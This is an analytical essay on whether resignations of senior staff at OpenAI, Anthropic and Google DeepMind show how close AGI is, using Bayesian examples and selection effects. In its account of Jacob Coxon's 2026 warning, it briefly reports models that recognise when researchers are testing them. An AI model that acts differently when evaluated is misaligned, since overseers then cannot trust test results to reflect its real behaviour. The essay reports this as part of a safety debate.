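On 5 August, The Information reported that John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had led the creation of ChatGPT, was moving to Anthropic, that Greg Brockman was taking leave until the end of the year, and that Peter Deng, a product leader who had joined OpenAI the year before, had left. The moves appeared to be unrelated, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that Deng had gone "in recent months", according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI co-founders step back as Schulman leaves for rival Anthropic*. The three moves looked simultaneous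 partly because one article reported them together.

The AI developer Benjamin de Kraker asked on X why prominent people kept leaving if OpenAI was "right on the verge of AGI". Tangermann quotes his question in *Why Are OpenAI’s Most Prominent Employees Leaving?*, alongside a much bolder post by Gary Marcus, who declared that August 2024 would be known as the month the generative AI bubble burst. Marcus wrote that the three departures "would be inconceivable if AGI or even just major profitability were close", and that investors would now lose confidence. In his newsletter, he compared OpenAI to WeWork, the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed in 2019. He doubted that OpenAI could justify its $80 billion valuation, and he found Brockman's leave the most shocking of the three moves.

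Investors did the opposite of what Marcus predicted. In late September, he called a proposed valuation of $150 billion "absolutely insane" in *OpenAI's slow-motion train wreck*. Within weeks, OpenAI had closed a funding round at $157 billion, as NBC10 Boston reports. Brockman, whose exit had shocked Marcus most, returned from leave in November, about seven weeks early, to a new role focused on technical problems, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Co-Founder Returns to Startup After Monthslong Leave* (2024). In 2026, Brockman announced the AGI era.

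Marcus could have been wrong about investors and Brockman but right about AGI. The argument has two premises:

1. Senior people at an AI company know how close it is to AGI.
2. People who know that AGI is close gain more by staying than by leaving.

If both premises were always true, leaving a company close to AGI would be "inconceivable", and a single senior resignation would prove that AGI was not close. If they are only usually true, a resignation makes it somewhat less likely that AGI is close, by an amount that depends on how often the premises fail.

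### Whether insiders know

Less than three months before he left, Schulman said in an interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that he didn't think AGI would arrive the following year, but that it "could be two or three years". Asked when AI would replace him in his own job, he answered, "Maybe five years."

Patel also asked what would still be missing once models could work coherently on long projects. Schulman suggested taste and the ability to deal with ambiguity, but admitted he couldn't say exactly which weaknesses would stop a model from being a fully functional colleague. He ran post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, so few people were better placed to know. He did know that OpenAI might next try training models on longer tasks, which he described as a new area with "a lot of low-hanging fruit". So an insider can know a lot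 about the next advance and still have to guess how many more AGI will take.

People within a company also know different things. The head of a product team may know the launch schedule without having seen the latest research results, and a researcher may not know about another team's secret experiments. Deng's exit was therefore weaker evidence than Schulman's, though Marcus counted them equally.

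### Whether they gain by staying

Schulman's departure also counts against the second premise, because he left even though he thought AGI might be two or three years away. He told colleagues he wanted to focus on alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, and to return to hands-on technical research. He added that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research well.

Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) found this explanation implausible in *AI #76*. Schulman had just taken over what remained of the safety work that Sutskever and Leike had led, and as a co-founder he could have done more for it at OpenAI than almost anyone. That is a good reason to suspect that he left something out. But the most obvious omission would be a complaint about OpenAI, which would not be evidence of how close AGI was. About six months later he left Anthropic too, for Mira Murati's start-up (Fortune,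 2025). If his first move was a sign that OpenAI was far from AGI, the second should be a sign that Anthropic was as well. A simpler explanation is that he was choosing between employers.

People who leave normally keep their vested shares, so money is a weaker reason to stay than it seems. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI shares were a "huge proportion of my net worth". He will still profit if OpenAI succeeds.

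Leaving OpenAI in 2024 carried an extra risk. Gwern, in *Is OpenAI OK?*, writes that the company could confiscate leavers' vested shares or forbid them ever to sell. Around the time Schulman left, OpenAI told US senators that it would not cancel vested shares, but Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't promise to let former employees sell them. The argument was therefore somewhat stronger at OpenAI in 2024 than at a company with ordinary terms.

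Even so, a researcher who expects AGI soon may lose little by moving. Suppose she has $30 million in vested OpenAI shares and $10 million in unvested ones, and she thinks AGI would make them worth ten times as much. She would then have $400 million if she stayed and $300 million if she left. But a competitor that wants her can offer $10 million of its own shares, and if those also rise tenfold, she has $400 million either way. She loses money by moving only if OpenAI succeeds and the competitor does not. Believing that OpenAI will reach AGI first would keep her there, but she could expect AGI next year without believing that.

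She may also care about more than money. A researcher who thinks AGI is near and dangerous has an urgent reason to work wherever she expects the best safety research. A founder may prefer controlling a small laboratory to advising the head of a large one, particularly when investors will fund it. Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $1 billion by September 2024, or about $100 million per employee, according to Fortune (2024). The Decoder concluded at the time that people such as Leike, Schulman and Sutskever seemed to have lost faith in OpenAI and not in the technology, since they had stayed in AI.

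The argument also assumes that people leave by choice. Another group of executives left OpenAI in August 2026, and one source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described the departures as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. If a company pushes someone out, we can't infer her expectations about AGI from her departure, and companies rarely announce which departures were forced.

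An exit would be much more telling if the researcher had worked on the most advanced models, given up a large unvested grant, and left AI altogether for a job she could have taken at any time. She would have had good information and a strong reason to stay, and fear of missing out evidently wouldn't have kept her there. None of the three exits in August 2024 came close to this.

### What OpenAI did next

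On 12 September 2024, just over five weeks after the news, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, explained the same day that its better reasoning came with major trade-offs for users, so it was not simply the next step up from GPT-4o, the company's previous leading model.

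The improvement was large but uneven. On the hardest problems in MATH, the set of competition problems that forecasters had misjudged, o1-preview scored 82% and GPT-4o scored 51%, according to Epoch AI's *o1-preview*. On practice papers for an American olympiad qualifying exam, o1-preview scored 31% and GPT-4o scored 6%. The two models were nearly level on graduate-level science questions, with o1-preview at 50% and GPT-4o at 49%. o1-preview ranked second among the 71 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time, but many better models have followed, and it now ranks 151st of 247.

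Thirteen days after the release of o1-preview, Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph announced that they were leaving. As the chief technology officer and two heads of research, they must have known about the model well before the public did. So senior people left OpenAI shortly before and after one of its most important advances.

o1-preview counts against the view that the August exits showed no breakthrough was coming. A reader made that argument in a comment on Marcus's newsletter, writing that he would never voluntarily leave a company if he expected a breakthrough within a year. Marcus had made a different claim, about AGI and major profitability, and o1-preview brought neither.

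One such case weakens the broader inference but can't refute it. Suppose that under one theory, a cluster of senior exits lowers the chance of a major advance in the next six months from 40% to 20%, and under another, it makes no difference. An advance is then twice as likely under the second theory, so someone who had thought the two equally plausible should give the second a probability of 67% after an advance occurs. Someone who believes the first theory can fairly reply that they expected an advance one time in five.

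The same thing happened two years later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within a month of the August 2026 exits. But these two cases came to mind because the company is famous, and a proper test would also count the clusters of exits after which little happened.

Marcus has done better on AGI itself. If "close" meant within two years, the deadline was August 2026. Brockman announced the AGI era a few weeks later, but a strict reading of the company's charter would still exclude today's systems. However, Marcus would have been equally right if Schulman had stayed. Someone who gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by then already thought it probably wouldn't, so its failure to arrive is little evidence that the departures revealed anything.

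### How far the exits should move an estimate

Suppose a listener in August 2024 thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. She believes that an AI company would have a 50% chance of losing people this senior over the year if AGI were near, and a 60% chance if it were far off. The difference reflects the grain of truth in the argument, since some people who expected AGI soon really would stay for it. She then hears that they have left:

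AGI near and exits: 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10

AGI far and exits: 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48

Probability that AGI is near = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.48) = 17%

Her estimate falls by about three percentage points. The exits are likely whatever employees believe about AGI, because people leave through ordinary turnover and after their equity vests.

Marcus's word "inconceivable" amounts to replacing the 50% with something close to zero. At 1%, her estimate would drop from 20% to 0.4%. The whole dispute is therefore about how likely senior people would be to leave a company on the verge of AGI. For her estimate to fall even to 5%, she would have to put that likelihood at about one in eight, which is hard to defend for a company whose executives had fought over its leadership less than a year before.

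By the same figures, she would have to raise her estimate from 20% to about 24% if a year passed without any such exits. People who make this argument rarely mention that upward revision. Someone who lowers the estimate after every resignation but never raises it after a year without one will become convinced that AGI is far off, whether or not it is.

She also has to decide how many exits to count as separate observations. If three exits were independent and each had the same two probabilities, she would do the calculation three times and end at about 13%. If all three came from one dispute, she would already have learned about it from the first exit and should stop at 17%.

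Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, who had led much the same safety work in turn, left within three months of each other. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, traces the background to the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, with Sutskever and Brockman on opposite sides. The first two exits probably share that cause. Schulman's may share some of it, since he inherited his last job at OpenAI from them. By August, nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, according to a former researcher's estimate reported in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*. Counting each departure as independent evidence about when AGI will arrive would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

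A competitor can also cause a cluster of departures. In January 2026, several people left Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, for OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that some of them had received "insane packages to return". He also suggested that OpenAI's Fidji Simo had seen a chance to disrupt the start-up's fundraising. By the argument made in August 2024, people returning to OpenAI should have been a sign that AGI was near. If they came back for the pay, others may have left for the same reason.

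### Exits over research direction

Some departures do reveal what people believe, but usually about how to build AGI. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after seven years because, he said, some kinds of research were difficult to pursue there. He was interested in continual learning, one of the abilities that Hassabis thinks may be missing from today's systems. According to Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, people close to Tworek said that OpenAI's leaders had refused his requests for more staff and computing power. They said this ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who favoured the existing design of language models.

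Tworek's resignation is better evidence than most because he understood OpenAI's most important recent advance as well as anyone and gave up a senior job to work on something else. He evidently thought that continual learning deserved more effort than OpenAI was giving it. But he left because Pachocki, who had at least as much information, disagreed. His departure therefore shows that two of the best-informed people in the field disagreed about the next step. Anyone who raises their estimate of the work remaining because Tworek left should lower it again because Pachocki was willing to lose him.

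Tworek's departure also doesn't show that he expected AGI to take long. A researcher who thinks that one ingredient is missing, and that he knows how to find it, may expect AGI sooner than the colleague who refused him the chips. OpenAI's language models have since improved a great deal, which supports Pachocki's choice for now, but a method can keep producing better products and still fall short of AGI.

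Yann LeCun left Meta to develop an alternative to language models. He had criticised them publicly for years while Meta was paying him, so people learned little about his opinion from his departure. They did learn that he was willing to stake the next part of his career on the alternative, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt. Whether he is right is a separate question, to be judged by how well the models perform.

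### Whether OpenAI lost its touch

Gwern read the departures more carefully than de Kraker or Marcus did. After Sutskever left, he asked whether OpenAI had lost what made it special. In 2020 it had far less money than its competitors but better taste, by which he meant a sense of which unproven ideas to bet on. It bet on making language models larger just as that began to work. Many of the people he credited with this, including Sutskever, Amodei and Karpathy, had since left.

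He described two possible worlds and thought there were few possibilities in between. In one, OpenAI was fine and would keep outpacing everyone else. In the other, it was like someone who has received a fatal dose of radiation but still feels well. OpenAI would report ever larger revenues while gradually slowing down, and it would miss the next big idea.

This claim is about which company will lead, and it has little bearing on when AGI will arrive. Gwern acknowledged that even a "braindead" OpenAI might reach AGI by spending enough on larger models, though others might get there first. He also expected the talent to go to Anthropic, Google or smaller labs, where it could speed up AGI as easily as delay it.

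OpenAI's later record fits neither world well. The company introduced reasoning models within months of Sutskever's exit, but he and others who left may have contributed to the research behind them, so o1-preview is weaker evidence about the people who remained than its timing suggests. GPT-6 Astra is a better test because OpenAI released it more than two years after Sutskever left. Gwern had wondered whether the company already had enough ideas for a GPT-6 at all. An unreleased OpenAI system has also solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A company without ideas would have struggled to build either system.

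But OpenAI did lose its clear lead. Early in 2026, a former employee quoted by Briefly said that Google and Anthropic had "consensus stronger models". By August, according to Axios, Brockman was rebuilding OpenAI's leadership in the hope of overtaking Anthropic among business customers, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* described the company as chasing its competitor. Anthropic's founders had themselves left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. An investor who took their exit as bad news for OpenAI's position would eventually have been right, but would have been wrong to conclude that AI progress was slowing, because ChatGPT, reasoning models and Anthropic's rise all came later.

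## Resignations offered as warnings

Some researchers say they quit AI companies because AI is becoming powerful quickly and the companies aren't handling it safely. This is the opposite of the reason observers inferred in August 2024. If these researchers know what their employers are about to build, their resignations could be evidence that AGI is near.

### Four beliefs that can make a researcher resign

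A researcher who resigns with a warning may hold one or more of these beliefs:

- AGI is near.
- AGI is dangerous, whenever it arrives.
- She can't trust this company to build it.
- She can do more good elsewhere.

Of the reasons researchers give for leaving, only the belief that AGI is near concerns timelines. A researcher who expected AGI in 2045 might still leave a company that had misled her. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic because getting papers approved had become harder, and he wrote that he could no longer do the work he thought most important. HeraldNet reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 because she doubted that it still wanted to support her work. She feared technology that manipulates its users or benefits only people who can afford it, and a company could cause either harm with today's chatbots.

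In practice, beliefs about danger and timing are related. Someone who thought dangerous AI was thirty years away would have little reason to quit this month, so quitting in a hurry over danger is some evidence that a person expects it sooner. The table lists what seven people who left with warnings probably knew, what they said about timing, and what they stood to lose.

| Person | Role | Likely access to unreleased models | Words about timing | What leaving put at stake |
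|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Partial | OpenAI is "fairly close" to AGI | Most of his family's wealth |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Head of alignment | High | No date | A senior post, soon replaced by one at Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | High | No date on leaving, "next few years" later | A senior post |
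| Steven Adler, OpenAI, late 2024 | Safety lead | High before launches | No date | Future pay, after four years of vesting |
| Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Research engineer in AGI safety | Probably some | "might be running out of time" | Future pay |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Researcher training new models | High, at two companies | "soon" | All his Anthropic shares |
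| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Led the writing of launch safety reports | High before launches | No date | Future pay, after three and a half years of vesting |

### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. When he left, OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, or roughly 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares, so he kept them. His refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose the money at the time.

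Kokotajlo could have left OpenAI and kept his shares by signing a non-disparagement agreement. He instead risked $1.7 million to stay free to criticise the company, which shows how little he trusted it but not when he expected AGI. The agreements also make other farewells from that period hard to interpret, because someone who signed might have praised OpenAI out of admiration or out of fear of losing her shares.

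In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he suspected other safety researchers had left because they shared his belief that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He said his own concerns had begun before the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023. He also objected to who controlled the company, saying that the removal of three directors who cared about AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal".

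Kokotajlo also expected fast progress before he saw anything inside OpenAI. In 2021, the year before he joined, he published a detailed scenario of AI development up to 2026. In *AI 2027*, his latest forecast, he and others predict that AI able to replace a company's research staff will arrive in 2027. If that proves right, "fairly close" meant about three years. His published forecasts are a much better guide to his timeline than his resignation, because they give dates that can turn out wrong.

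Leike's reasons were mostly about OpenAI. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) report his complaint that the company's safety culture had lost out to products. He also said his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Within two weeks Leike was leading similar work at Anthropic, so he evidently thought another company would let him do it better. He said the world was long overdue in getting serious about AGI, which suggests he didn't think it was remote, but he gave no date.

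When Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. His title made his exit sound like a judgment about timing, but people can be unready for something that is still far away. He said he was leaving to publish freely and be independent, so he mainly thought he could do more elsewhere. A better source for his timeline is the Hard Fork podcast, where he said that December that within the next few years AI would be able to do basically anything a person can do remotely on a computer. He could equally have said this as an employee.

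Adler made the broadest complaint. He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and said that no laboratory had solved alignment, according to Fortune (2025). That criticism applies to OpenAI's competitors too, so it is about the danger of AGI more than about one employer. He also wondered whether humanity would survive until he retired. His retirement could be decades away, so that fear is compatible with a fairly long timeline.

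### "What did Ilya see?"

Ilya Sutskever's departure shows how easily people attribute beliefs to a departing researcher who never expressed them. After he and other directors tried to remove Altman in November 2023, people online asked what he had seen, and many guessed that it was a frightening breakthrough. Fortune (2024) revived the question when he resigned the following May. But in his farewell message he mentioned no breakthrough and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. He said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally.

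Sutskever's warm farewell from OpenAI in May 2024 proves little, for the reason already given. What he said privately before the attempt to remove Altman is better evidence against a hidden breakthrough. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarizes an article in The Atlantic, quotes him telling three board members that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". In a memo to the board, he also accused Altman of lying. Both complaints are about Altman himself, and they explain the attempt to remove him without any secret discovery.

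Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, worked on the safety team that Sutskever and Leike led. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that Leike's resignation shocked him, but he described Sutskever's only as coming after the fight over the board.

Sutskever had certainly seen unreleased research, including early work on the reasoning methods that OpenAI later used in o1, so the people who guessed that OpenAI had something new were partly right. But they had no evidence that it made him leave, and chief scientists who stay always see unreleased research too.

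### The warnings of 2026

Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than any earlier one over safety. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the whole statement, in which Coxon predicts that AI systems will soon be superhuman and able to "hack anything", and says that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

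Coxon said more clearly than most of the others that he believed AGI is near, but he gave no forecast. His phrase "could kill us all by the end of the decade" requires only some chance of superhuman AI by then. His accusation against Anthropic was also narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but worried it would in future.

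Few people were better placed than Coxon to know about unreleased models, but most of the evidence he gave was public. He pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and to models that recognise when researchers are testing them. He may have left out confidential results, so his silence about a breakthrough doesn't show that there wasn't one. But listeners who become more worried about a secret breakthrough are relying on his tone rather than on anything he reported.

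His exit counts against treating departures as a sign that AGI is far off. He had worked on the most advanced models, gave up shares and, according to The Next Web, left the industry altogether. Someone who knew only those facts might have concluded that he expected no major advances, but he was afraid of how much progress was coming.

Chughtai left DeepMind in July but did not announce it until 14 September, six days after Coxon's post. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI "has the potential to kill us all". *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he pointed to the staggering improvement in AI since early 2022 and to the Hugging Face attack. He was better placed than most people to see what might come next, but neither piece of evidence depended on inside knowledge. 凤凰网's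 *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026) adds that he was still optimistic that AI could go well, and that he had joined BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to work on AI safety.

Robinson's warning depended least on timelines, because if he is right about OpenAI's culture, the company needs to change it however soon AGI arrives. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he probably knew a lot about each model before the public did. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. This approach "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and the failures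 grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted safeguards as strict as those at nuclear plants, a demand that Bloomberg put in its headline, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

Two other safety researchers left for METR that August. Josh Engels left DeepMind, turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and said there was a real chance of serious harm from AI within five years. Joe Benton left Anthropic and wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that people may be sharing the world with AI smarter than anyone alive "within the next couple of years". He came closer to giving a date than anyone in the table except Brundage, but "may" leaves the probability open. Both men said they moved because they could do more about the danger from outside the companies.

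Chughtai, Engels and Benton had all left before Coxon posted, so they didn't copy his decision, but they spoke publicly after he did. Benton wrote that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more. All four resigned soon after the Hugging Face attack in July and cited it or similar incidents, so a listener who already knew about the attack should not count their warnings as four independent discoveries. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI reportedly dismissed over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information should not be counted with these four, since they didn't choose to leave.

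The companies hardly disputed the danger. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to Coxon, and Google did not immediately comment on Chughtai. But within a week of Coxon's post, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay urging the industry to slow down its most advanced systems, and Altman and Musk supported him. Robinson had criticised the habit of strengthening safeguards only after something goes wrong. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices, which does not address that criticism.

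### What giving up money shows

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Suppose he had an $8 million grant, earned evenly over four years, with nothing paid out for the first six months. Someone who only wanted attention would probably have waited until November, collected $1 million, and then published the same warning.

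An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that this protects him from any suspicion that he stands to make millions. That goes too far, because he still owns shares in OpenAI, which is preparing its own stock market listing. But he wrote that the world may need a temporary ban on improving AI models, and a ban would be bad for those shares.

Giving up shares is costly, but it is weak evidence that AGI is near. A researcher who expects her company to build AGI soon should value its shares more and find them harder to give up, unless she also expects a catastrophe or thinks it would be wrong to profit. A colleague who thinks the company is overvalued can give up the same shares easily. When someone also makes a clear public statement, giving up shares mainly shows that the statement is sincere.

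Suppose a reader sees a warning that AGI is near and is 75% sure that the writer believes it. She then learns that he gave up his shares, which she thinks a sincere writer is ten times as likely to do as an insincere one. Her odds that he is sincere rise from 3:1 to 30:1, a probability of about 97%. Under the invented figures from the start, she would put the probability that AGI is near at 64% if she knew that he believed it, and at 33% if she knew that he didn't.

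Before she learns of the sacrifice: 0.75 × 64% + 0.25 × 33% = 56%

After she learns of it: 0.97 × 64% + 0.03 × 33% = 63%

Even a much larger sacrifice couldn't raise her above 64%. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer may have been sincere, but three years later OpenAI's researchers were still choosing which ideas to pursue.

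### Leaving or objecting from within

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. He warned that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. He also noticed that leaving doesn't protect people from some harms. Parents who move their child out of a failing public school still live among people the school educated badly. In the same way, Coxon can stop working on Anthropic's models but can't escape their effects on the world.

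Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, spoke out without resigning. He publicly replied to Coxon's post with "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he considered the risk from current models low.

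Coxon and Hubinger worked for the same company and had similar fears, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. They differed over where they could do the most good and whether working on such systems was acceptable at all. Someone who counted only resignations would miss Hubinger's fears.

Hubinger's estimate is also weaker evidence about timing than it seems, because people with very different timelines could give the same estimate. If only superhuman AI could kill everyone, the figure is the chance that such AI arrives within ten years, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone within that time. Someone who puts these chances at 90% and 12% gets about 11%, as does someone who puts them at 50% and 22%, or at 20% and 55%.

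He also didn't need secret information to reach it. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Their answers weren't limited to a single decade, so Hubinger is more worried than they were, but most of them had never worked at a leading AI company.

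Unlike Coxon, Hubinger kept his job and his shares. He admitted that his employer, Anthropic, lacked a plan, and he did so only weeks before it asked the public to invest. The cynical explanation, that frightening talk makes Anthropic's product seem powerful, doesn't account for that. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says that Hubinger means what he says and has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. That record is at least as good a sign of sincerity as giving up shares.

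Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also replied to Coxon, writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In his thread, reproduced by The Code, he says he stays because he hopes his work will make extinction less likely. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow the automated development of AI. Signing carried little risk, since Amodei and other senior people signed too, but the letter shows that concern was common among people who had no intention of resigning. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable safety-related departure or collective statement since 2023, and said that support from colleagues still at the company made it different.

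### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to resign. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that safety teams weren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with their employers' main goal of shipping the next model. He rejected each company's belief that it has to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He also had jobs to offer at LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he had founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

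Bengio acknowledged that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. METR's report on Anthropic supports this point, since it relied on interviews with about 15 employees. Benton says that many safety researchers also fear that less conscientious people would replace them. This fear makes more sense for some jobs than for others. Anthropic can probably find another pretraining researcher as good as Coxon, so his leaving doesn't slow the company much or make it less safe. Bengio was asking alignment specialists to leave, but they are harder to replace, and one of them may be the only person in a meeting who objects to a launch.

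The case for staying has a weakness that Hirschman saw in American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts. An official can always tell himself that things would be worse without him, and this sounds more convincing as the policy gets worse. In a passage from TIME that Bengio quotes, Coxon described something similar at AI companies, an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and focus on making their own work as safe as they can. A researcher can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave. If she hasn't set such a limit, outsiders can learn little from her staying about whether she thinks the company is safe.

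Bengio's call makes later resignations weaker evidence about timelines. Suppose that before the call, safety researchers who thought AGI was near had a 10% chance of resigning in the next six months, and those who didn't had a 5% chance. A resignation would then have had a likelihood ratio of 2, raising a listener's estimate that the researcher thought AGI was near from 50% to 67%. If the call adds ten percentage points to both chances, they become 20% and 15%, the ratio falls to 4/3, and the listener's estimate rises only to 57%.

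If the call instead persuades mostly people who already think AGI is near, the ratio could stay at 2 or rise. But Bengio appealed to anyone who puts safety first, including people who expect AGI in fifteen years and distrust the companies. Robinson published his essay five days before the call, so Bengio's article can't have prompted him. A researcher who leaves for LawZero next spring may be answering Bengio, taking an attractive job or reacting to an alarming result, and an outsider will have trouble telling which.

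## Who joins, who stays and who is heard

If many safety researchers resign, as Bengio has urged them to, the people still working at AI companies will be less worried about AI on average, even if nobody changes their mind. This would be a selection effect, a distortion caused by observing people who are not a random sample. Selection also affects who joins the companies and whose opinions reach the public, so current and former employees may give a misleading picture of what well-informed people believe about AGI.

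### Who joins

Researchers who expect AGI soon have a good reason to join a company that is trying to build it, while those who think it is a fantasy would often rather work elsewhere. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI soon, and the companies hire 40% of them and 5% of the other 800. The companies then employ 80 believers and 40 doubters, so two-thirds of their staff expect AGI soon, compared with 20% of all 1,000 researchers. Among the 880 researchers outside, the share is now 14%. Insiders and outsiders disagree sharply, although nobody has seen a secret model or learned anything new.

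Real forecasts have shown a gap in this direction. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares public predictions made since 2000. For each person, it uses the year by which they seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

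People working specifically on AGI expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did, according to a 2015 comparison that combined predictions made over at least 12 years. It included only six predictions from the other researchers, far too few to establish what that group thinks.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that selection makes experts' dates too early, probably by decades. Most of the error would be in the AGI researchers' dates, because there are so few of them. If they make up 5% of the field, the 18-year gap comes entirely from selection, and the field is right on average, then the correct date is about 2050, treating the medians as averages (0.05 × 2033 + 0.95 × 2051). That would make the AGI researchers' date 17 years too early and everyone else's one year too late.

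Selection can explain why insiders agree with each other, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The AGI researchers may have known more, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Good judgement could also have led people both to expect AGI soon and to join a company building it. Someone who realised in 2018 how much language models would improve as they grew had reason to shorten her timeline and to apply to OpenAI.

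### Newer comparisons of insiders and outsiders

Recent studies disagree about how much the views of AI company researchers and academics differ. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI could take over AI research. Most of the seven who worked at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to this, while the nine academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Four people who had left such companies had mixed views. The sample was small and not random, and most of the 182 people invited did not take part.

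The interviews also suggest that people adopt the views of those around them. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to talk about AI improving itself. A PhD student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If companies and academia each reward their own prevailing opinion, some of the gap between their researchers' views would appear even if companies hired at random.

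Academics' doubts are often about current methods. In an early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough to produce AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Someone with that doubt could still expect AGI soon from a new approach.

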